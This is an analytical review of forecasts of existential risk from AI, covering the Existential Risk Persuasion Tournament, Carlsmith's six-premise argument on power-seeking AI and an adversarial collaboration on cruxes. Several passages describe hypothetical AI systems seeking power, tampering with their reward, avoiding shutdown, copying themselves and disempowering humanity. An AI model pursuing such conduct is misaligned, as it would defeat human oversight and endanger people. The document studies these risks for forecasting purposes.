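Expert forecasts have erred in both directions. Of 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, researchers had moved 15 to later dates by 2023. Forecasts for some other milestones quickly moved earlier. For example, AI Impacts reports that the date by which machines could fully replace AI researchers moved 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. These errors and the effects of wording make the exact years unreliable, although the recent trend towards earlier HLMI dates is clear. The 2042 date has a further weakness, because researchers gave those answers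 21 months before AI Impacts published them.

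## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: risk divided by cause, severity and date

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) could change each other's minds about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and they spent much of that time arguing with each other. By comparison, most people complete the AI Impacts survey alone in about 16 minutes.

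The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers. That must be a slip, because her table has answers from 88 superforecasters, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 89 who took the survey before the tournament. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on threats to humanity in general.

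The institute advertised for experts and chose among the volunteers, so the experts, unlike ESPAI respondents, are not a sample of their professions. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and forecast again. The published medians come from the fourth and last stage.

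The institute gave prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Outcomes in 2100 would be known too late to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and whoever predicted best got the highest score. This rewards people for understanding views they don't share. As Hadshar describes it, though, the score did not depend on a participant's own estimate for 2100, so participants had less incentive to get that estimate right than they would with a bet.

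### Two severities and three dates

The XPT asked two questions about the danger from AI. One concerned a catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The other concerned extinction, which included any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants gave a probability for each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | Group (number of answers) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
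|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction by 2100, the tournament's full report gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% around the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% around the AI experts' median. The general experts on existential risk had a median of 4.75%, with an interval of 1.9% to 14%. These intervals show how far each median might have moved if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind, not how unsure each forecaster was or how widely the forecasters differed. The AI experts' interval is wide because so few AI experts took part, but its low end is still above the superforecasters' median.

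The distinctions by severity and date are useful, but they do not separate misuse, authoritarian control and misaligned goals. The XPT questions cover disempowerment only if a great many people die. Someone who expects AI systems to take over peacefully and rule forever would count that in full on ESPAI's general item but could answer 0% to both XPT questions. The same is true of someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent.

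Estimates for this wider kind of disaster could fall between those for extinction and catastrophe, as a commenter on Hadshar's post assumed, but they could just as well be higher than both, because a permanent loss of control need not kill a tenth of humanity. Someone guessed in reply that the organisers chose to ask about deaths because deaths are easier to define. The institute later asked about "existential catastrophe" instead, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up with concerned and sceptical participants.

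### AI beside other causes

XPT participants also forecast the risk of catastrophe and extinction from other causes. The figures below are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, and the last column is the extinction risk divided by the catastrophe risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
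| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They gave AI a low probability of causing a catastrophe, but their figures imply that such a catastrophe would be about ten times as likely to lead to extinction as one caused by nuclear weapons.

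The institute asked about the total risk separately, so the total can be compared with the sum of the causes. For catastrophe, the causes add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% for any cause. For extinction, they add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. Causes missing from the table may account for part of the difference. Medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for the total, and some superforecasters may have chosen 1% for the total because it is a round number.

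The figures in the two pathogen rows come from a survey after the tournament. The institute's funders worried that open discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys. Of the biological risks, superforecasters and experts disagreed most about extinction from engineered pathogens. Biorisk experts gave it a median probability of 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%, but only seven of those experts completed the survey.

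### A pathogen that people make with AI

The extinction question asked for the chance that "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The wording leaves unclear whether a virus that terrorists designed with an AI system would count, since both the AI and the virus would help to cause the deaths. A reader could include only disasters caused by AI systems acting by themselves, or any disaster that could not have happened without AI.

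At least some of the teams interpreted the question broadly. One wrote that ordinary AI, well short of human level, could cause a catastrophe through its use in war or in work with nuclear material and pathogens. Another argued that armed forces would adopt AI without understanding it and so make nuclear war more likely. But many forecasters cited a different scenario involving pathogens, in which an AI system itself develops or releases one.

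The other rows of the table limit how much this ambiguity can matter. A virus that people design with AI is still an engineered pathogen, and superforecasters gave all engineered pathogens together a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about a fortieth of their 0.38% for AI. They gave nuclear weapons 0.074%, about a fifth of the AI figure. Even if all those disasters also counted as caused by AI, more than three quarters of the AI figure would have to come from something else. The limit is much looser for catastrophe. Engineered pathogens, at 0.8%, could account for more than a third of the 2.13% for AI, and nuclear war could account for all of it.

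This reasoning treats medians as if they were one person's beliefs. It also fails if superforecasters counted AI-designed viruses under AI but not in the pathogen question. With those reservations, it suggests that superforecasters thinking about extinction by AI mostly did not have in mind people using a virus or a nuclear weapon. The same reasoning doesn't work for the experts, because the AI experts' 3% and the biorisk experts' 1% come from different people.

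### From catastrophe to extinction

Almost any route to extinction passes through the death of a tenth of humanity. (A very slow decline would be an exception, because the catastrophe question allowed only five years.) So, for one forecaster,

chance of extinction = chance of catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe becomes extinction

Dividing the median extinction forecast for 2100 by the median catastrophe forecast gives the probability of extinction if a catastrophe occurs, which is 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18% for superforecasters and 3 / 12 = 25% for AI experts. The experts' probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction given a catastrophe is only 1.4 times as high. Multiplying these ratios gives the 7.9-fold difference between the two extinction forecasts. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will kill people on a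 vast scale, and much less about whether anyone would survive if it did.

A ratio of two medians can differ a great deal from the typical person's ratio. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1.8%, 1% and 18%. The medians are 10% and 1.8%, and their ratio is 18%, the same as the superforecasters'. But two of the three forecasters think a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of leading to extinction. The medians are also uncertain. If the AI experts' catastrophe median stayed at 12% while their extinction median moved across its confidence interval, their ratio could be anywhere from 4% to 83%. The institute could improve on this by calculating each participant's ratio and publishing the median of those ratios.

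The result also depends on the date. This table applies the same division to all three:

| By | AI experts' catastrophe estimate, as a multiple of superforecasters' | Step to extinction, superforecasters | Step to extinction, AI experts | AI experts' extinction estimate, as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 1% | 6% | 200 |
| 2050 | 6.8 | 4% | 22% | 37 |
| 2100 | 5.6 | 18% | 25% | 7.9 |

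For the period to 2050, the groups disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is to lead to extinction almost as much as they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The agreement in the last row comes entirely from the second half of the century. Between 2050 and 2100, superforecasters add 1.4 percentage points of catastrophe risk and 0.35 points of extinction risk, a ratio of 25%. AI experts add 7 points and 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%. This rough calculation suggests that the two groups see a similar chance of extinction from an AI catastrophe in 2080, but not from one in 2040, which superforecasters think humanity would almost certainly survive. AI experts place 37% of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while superforecasters place 8% there.

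### How much of the gap is about dates

The experts expected very powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, which fits that pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

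A survey after the tournament tested the effect of dates more directly, by asking for the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Another version assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same people had said in the tournament:

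| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about dates | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

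When both groups assume AGI by 2070 and forecast to 2200, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks from a factor of nine to a little over two. Much of the change comes from the extra century, since the superforecasters' estimate triples between 2100 and 2200 while the experts' rises by only a sixth. Superforecasters evidently doubt both that AGI will come soon and that its worst harms would soon follow.

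In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 1.8 to 4. Ratios are the more natural measure for explaining how one group's estimate came to be nine times the other's, but points matter more to a government that wants to know how many lives are at stake, and the difference in points remains large even after the groups agree on a date. The later survey's question was also worded differently, referring to extinction without mentioning the threshold of 5,000 people.

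The answers do not fit together perfectly. A person who held the superforecasters' medians could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since 0.225% is 22.5% of 1%. The same calculation for the AI experts gives at most 33%, which is low for a group that gave AGI a 9% chance within eight years. One reader of Hadshar's post called the implied dates strange. Medians from different questions need not combine like one person's beliefs, but participants may also not have based their risk estimates on when they expected AGI. There was reason to suspect the same in the AI Impacts data.

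Timing still seems to matter more in the XPT than in ESPAI, where removing the 100-year limit left the median unchanged. ESPAI surveyed only AI researchers, while the XPT compared AI experts with superforecasters, who, by one participant's account, had heard for decades that human-level AI was thirty years away. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the dispute over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become.

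### What the teams argued over

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar sorted the arguments by whether they supported a higher or a lower estimate. She did not sort them by who made them, so they show why high and low forecasters disagreed, but are only indirect evidence of why experts and superforecasters did.

To support high forecasts, teams named many possible weapons, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanobots, control of supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. They spent as much effort explaining why an AI system would use them. Several arguments rest on Russell's point that a capable system has reason to avoid being switched off, here by people who catch it tampering with its own reward. Others don't require conflict with people. One team imagined a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to keep metal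 from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. In another scenario, rival AI systems fight over resources and wipe out humanity as a by-product.

The low forecasters' most common objection was that killing all but 5,000 people, the threshold for extinction, would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. On this view, an AI system trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt these people down. Another team compared them to raccoons, which humans have never felt the need to exterminate. Forecasters also expected the world's armed forces to notice an AI system seizing mines and chip factories, and to fight back.

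These objections explain why the step from catastrophe to extinction is well below 100% in both groups, but they barely address whether people would still be in charge. If an AI system destroyed every state but left people alive in the Sahara, that would count as survival in the XPT. One argument for a low estimate was that AI systems would rather control people than destroy them, since people are a useful resource, but in ESPAI the same belief would be a reason to give a high estimate.

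Teams also disagreed about whether anyone would give AI systems the means to do harm. Low forecasters thought that people would recognise the danger, keep a human in the loop and never let an AI system launch nuclear weapons. High forecasters replied that people would put efficiency first, and that generals who wanted faster decisions would hand over more and more of them to AI. This disagreement is as much about governments and companies as about machines, so knowledge of machine learning may not help settle it. Teams were also divided over whether the growing field of safety research would find solutions or was falling behind, with perhaps only a few chances to get things right.

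A more basic disagreement was whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. Sceptics argued that scaling up existing methods would not be enough and cited earlier predictions that had failed. Their opponents pointed to GPT-3, which could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to, and to systems that had exceeded forecasts.

### Four months with little movement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views during four months of discussion. Between the surveys before and after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens fell by a factor of about ten, while the experts' rose slightly. The tournament had no question on engineered pathogens for the teams to debate, so, unlike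 the AI result, this divergence was not a failure of persuasion.

The release of GPT-4 made little difference either. In May 2023, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't, as Scott Alexander recounts in *The Extinction Tournament*.

The format may explain some of the stalemate. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that most of its value came in the first couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman level. By the time experts and superforecasters met in the same teams, they had been working for months and many had lost interest. Another participant recalled somebody estimating that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. Careless answers like that barely affect a median, but they give other participants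 little reason to change their minds.

McCluskey did persuade one person, who couldn't see how a machine could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he came to see the problem as possibly solvable. The exchange worked because his doubt was specific, whereas many superforecasters had a vaguer suspicion that AI was being overhyped again, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look more closely.

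Participants may also have anchored on numbers they had seen elsewhere. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%, and a commenter on Hadshar's post suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure. The suspicion is reasonable, since the institute's own experiment moved the public's estimates by a factor of nearly a million. But superforecasters read the same list and gave 0.38%, so the list alone cannot have determined anyone's answer.

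The two groups agreed much more about what to do, even though their extinction estimates differed by a factor of eight. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answered it by putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with other dangers, so the two groups may have prioritized it for different reasons.

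### The first check on accuracy

By mid-2025 the institute could score the 38 forecasts with the nearest dates. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Three other questions were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

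The experts were therefore less surprised than the superforecasters on the subject that divides them most. Across all questions, however, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate. Experts were further off on two measures of climate technology because they overestimated progress more. For example, they predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

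The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' forecasting record, a common reason for preferring their estimate of 0.38%, is therefore not a good reason to prefer it. The result does not support the experts' 3% either. Many of the scored questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, and a person can do well on those without any insight into how advanced AI would behave.

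Before these results were in, reciprocal scores had seemed to support the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting other people's answers gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts gave it 0.24%, a twelfth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five members. Superforecasters also owed their higher scores to predicting one another, while the two groups predicted experts' answers equally well. Many superforecasters already knew each other's thinking, so their higher scores may reflect that familiarity more than any knowledge of AI.

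The unexpectedly fast progress in AI is more direct evidence about when a catastrophe might happen than about how likely one is. If superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they expected slow progress, the Olympiad result should lead them to move some of the risk earlier. Their median estimate for 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070. The higher figure is still half of what AI experts in the same survey gave without that assumption.

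## Risk divided into premises and points of dispute

The XPT divided AI risk by severity and date, but these divisions do not show which steps toward catastrophe forecasters disagree about. Two other projects tried to identify those steps. In one, superforecasters gave a probability for each premise of a single argument that AI will lead to catastrophe. In the other, people with opposing views spent eight weeks looking for future events that would change each other's minds.

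### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to humanity, so people might survive it. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of ESPAI.

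The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans to reach their objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the six figures then gives the chance that every premise holds:

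0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

The table compares his figures with the medians of superforecasters who later worked through the same premises.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
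| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
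| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but gave only the new total. Only premises 3 and 5 could each have doubled the product alone, by rising from 40% to about 80%. Raising any one of the others to 100% would have increased it by about half at most.

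### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

Open Philanthropy gave Good Judgment, a forecasting company, a $231,000 contract to support the superforecasters' review. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first read the report and answered alone. They then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could revise their answers in May 2023.

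These superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures on the first three premises. They thought APS systems were more likely to arrive by 2070 and were more inclined to think that safe ones would be much harder to build. They were far more optimistic on the fourth premise, which nearly cancels out those differences. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so they almost agree on how likely AI systems are to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

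Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that the damage would then grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, compared with the superforecasters' 5%. Both this premise and the fourth depend largely on whether people react in time. Carlsmith doubts the fourth partly because earlier, smaller failures would serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on this scale. The superforecasters seem to have had more faith than he did in such corrections.

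This is consistent with the XPT results. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 than about whether anyone would survive if it did. A trillion dollars of damage is a far smaller disaster than that. If Carlsmith's views are typical of worried experts, the main dispute is over whether a failure that did a trillion dollars of damage would go on to kill a tenth of humanity.

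The sixth premise accounts for another factor of 2.4. Someone who expects AI systems to run the world well could reject it while accepting the first five. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on AI debates in the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. By that scheme, the fifth premise is mostly causal and the sixth mostly definitional and moral, so a good forecasting record is less reason to trust an answer to the sixth. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for the sixth premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

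The superforecasters also differed widely, which the medians don't show. Of the 18 who gave a single number for the overall risk in the first round, five gave 5% or more, and the highest gave 15%. Two others estimated 0.1% for nearly opposite reasons. One put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 5% and the chance of disempowerment, if the earlier premises held, at 40%. The other put these chances at 90% and 1%. If such systems appeared tomorrow, the first person's estimate should rise about twentyfold, while the second's should hardly change.

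### Whether multiplying lowers the answer

Critics of this method argue that a long chain of premises produces an estimate that is too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could have affected his estimate.

People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that controlling AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, 10%. Without further information, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But if premise 4 has come true, control is probably hard, which makes premise 5 more likely too. The correct figure is

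0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, even for premises she has no reason to doubt, multiplying her probabilities gives at most 73% for three premises and 53% for six. Her overall estimate therefore depends partly on how many premises the argument is divided into.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can obscure how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his own argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is weak support, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to the original numbers when he chose the new ones.

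The third objection is that disaster could happen even if some of the premises are false, and Carlsmith agrees. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that does not meet his definition might seek power anyway. He calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out misuse and catastrophes from misaligned systems that do not seek power, so his estimate for all AI risks would have to be higher still.

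The superforecasters' figures are weak evidence about the bias, because medians from separate questions need not multiply to the median of the total. In May 2023 their direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians, which is consistent with the bias. In September 2022 their direct estimate was 0.3%, lower than the product of 0.9%.

Comparing each person's overall figure with the product of their own answers on the six premises is more informative. Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a single overall figure in the first round, 13 gave one that equals or nearly equals that product, so they had probably just multiplied. Four of the other five gave a figure higher than their product. One of them answered 5% when the product was 0.007%, and another answered 15% when it was 0.4%. Forecasters who don't simply multiply may therefore give much higher figures, but this is only five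 people, and they may have been including routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

Good Judgment also asked about AGI without dividing the question into premises. In May 2023, the superforecasters' median probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, was 6%. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the combined probability is 2.4%, more than twice their estimate for a catastrophe by 2070. The later deadline could explain the whole difference, so the comparison doesn't show whether multiplying the premises' probabilities had lowered their earlier answers.

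### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. To find the source of the dispute, they had the two sides work together to establish what evidence would change either side's mind. The peer-reviewed article on the project is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

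The organisers chose people who already disagreed. All 11 sceptics had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the XPT, and had stood out for arguing their forecasts well and being cooperative. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in their fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to give a probability above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The size of the gap between the groups is therefore a result of the selection and is not evidence of how common either view is.

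Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition, narrower than Carlsmith's, covered extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count, although it could satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises. One reader of the summary that Hadshar and her co-authors posted online objected to this focus and gave extremely bad outcomes from AI roughly five times the probability of extinction.

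The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, while the sceptics' barely changed, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, so part of this small convergence came from how the outcome was defined. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

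McCluskey and others had complained that the XPT discussions were too shallow, but shallow discussion is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement here. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read each other's reasoning on a forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls, and most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. When the organisers asked everyone afterwards for each side's best arguments, the lists that opponents wrote mostly matched the side's own. People can still summarise an argument well without appreciating its strength, and one sceptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the other group.

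Both sides used a version of Carlsmith's method. Sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would need many things to go wrong in a short time, and concerned participants answered that survival would need many things to go right. Dividing either outcome into the steps it requires can make that outcome look unlikely.

### What a crux is and how much it would close

In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would be expected to change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the cruxes were about events before 2030. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them, and about an hour each on four questions the organisers had developed in more detail.

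For each crux, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and their estimate of catastrophe if it was. The organisers worked out the estimate for a no from the fact that the two must average to the person's present estimate:

present estimate = chance of yes × estimate if yes + chance of no × estimate if no

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of somebody who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that the answer to a crux will be yes, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it were. If the answer were no, her estimate would have to be (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

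They used two measures. The value of information is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their estimate, in either direction. The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer would bring two people's estimates. They calculated both on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%.

Two people can both expect the answer to a crux question to bring their estimates closer, because each can expect the other to move. Neither can consistently expect their own estimate to rise, since they would then have reason to raise it now. Suppose a concerned person at 20% thinks a yes and a no are equally likely, and would move to 30% after a yes or 10% after a no. A sceptic at 0.1% gives a yes only a 1% chance, and would move to 5% after a yes or 0.05% after a no. The present gap is 19.9 points. The concerned person expects it to shrink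 to 17.5 points on average, because she thinks the sceptic may well have to go up. The sceptic expects it to shrink to about 10, because he is nearly sure that she will have to come down. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides predict its answer differently. If they agreed about how likely a yes was, they would expect no change in the gap, unless the answer could reverse which of them was more worried.

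These are the median answers for some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned, sceptics | Concerned estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
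| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause human extinction | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages above 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

(The rows need not satisfy the formula, because the medians in one row can come from different people.)

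The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. For the median pair of one person from each group, it would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this typical of the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned side would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without showing these abilities.

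Otherwise, the two sides seldom found the same questions informative. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mainly about whether researchers would learn to align AI systems, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. Of the 2030 questions, whether alignment researchers would change their minds was the most useful to the median concerned participant but useless to the median sceptic. Whether economic growth would speed up in the 2020s was useless to both. Whether growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 was more informative to the concerned group than any of the 2030 questions, but the answer may not be known for decades.

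No single event before 2030 explains much of the gap, partly for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, however good the question. Participants also gave no estimates for several events happening together, which might change their risk estimates more than any one event would. And they may have imagined different things when supposing that an event had happened. If the event is an AI system resisting shutdown, a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality that meets the wording, while a concerned participant pictures a system defying a government.

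### Mechanism, speed or outlook

The two groups agreed that very capable AI will probably exist this century. The sceptics' median chance of AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI with such cognitive abilities would still lack physical ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The dispute about speed is thus mostly about how quickly AI would gain power from its cognitive ability.

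The groups were much closer when asked about a longer horizon and a wider range of harms. The median chance of at least one of several severe outcomes in the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. Since each figure is a total across outcomes, people can reach similar figures while expecting quite different outcomes.

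The thousand-year question also changed both the deadline and the outcome. Another question kept the 2100 deadline and widened only the outcome, to the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups were much closer by ratio than on existential catastrophe, but further apart in percentage points. Including disasters that leave survivors therefore doesn't remove the disagreement. The longer horizon probably explains much of the closer agreement on the thousand-year question, though including low well-being may also have contributed.

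Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed in general outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Each group gave importance to its own peers changing their minds, which could also reflect a difference in outlook, but the researchers think it more likely that people take such a change as a sign of new evidence.

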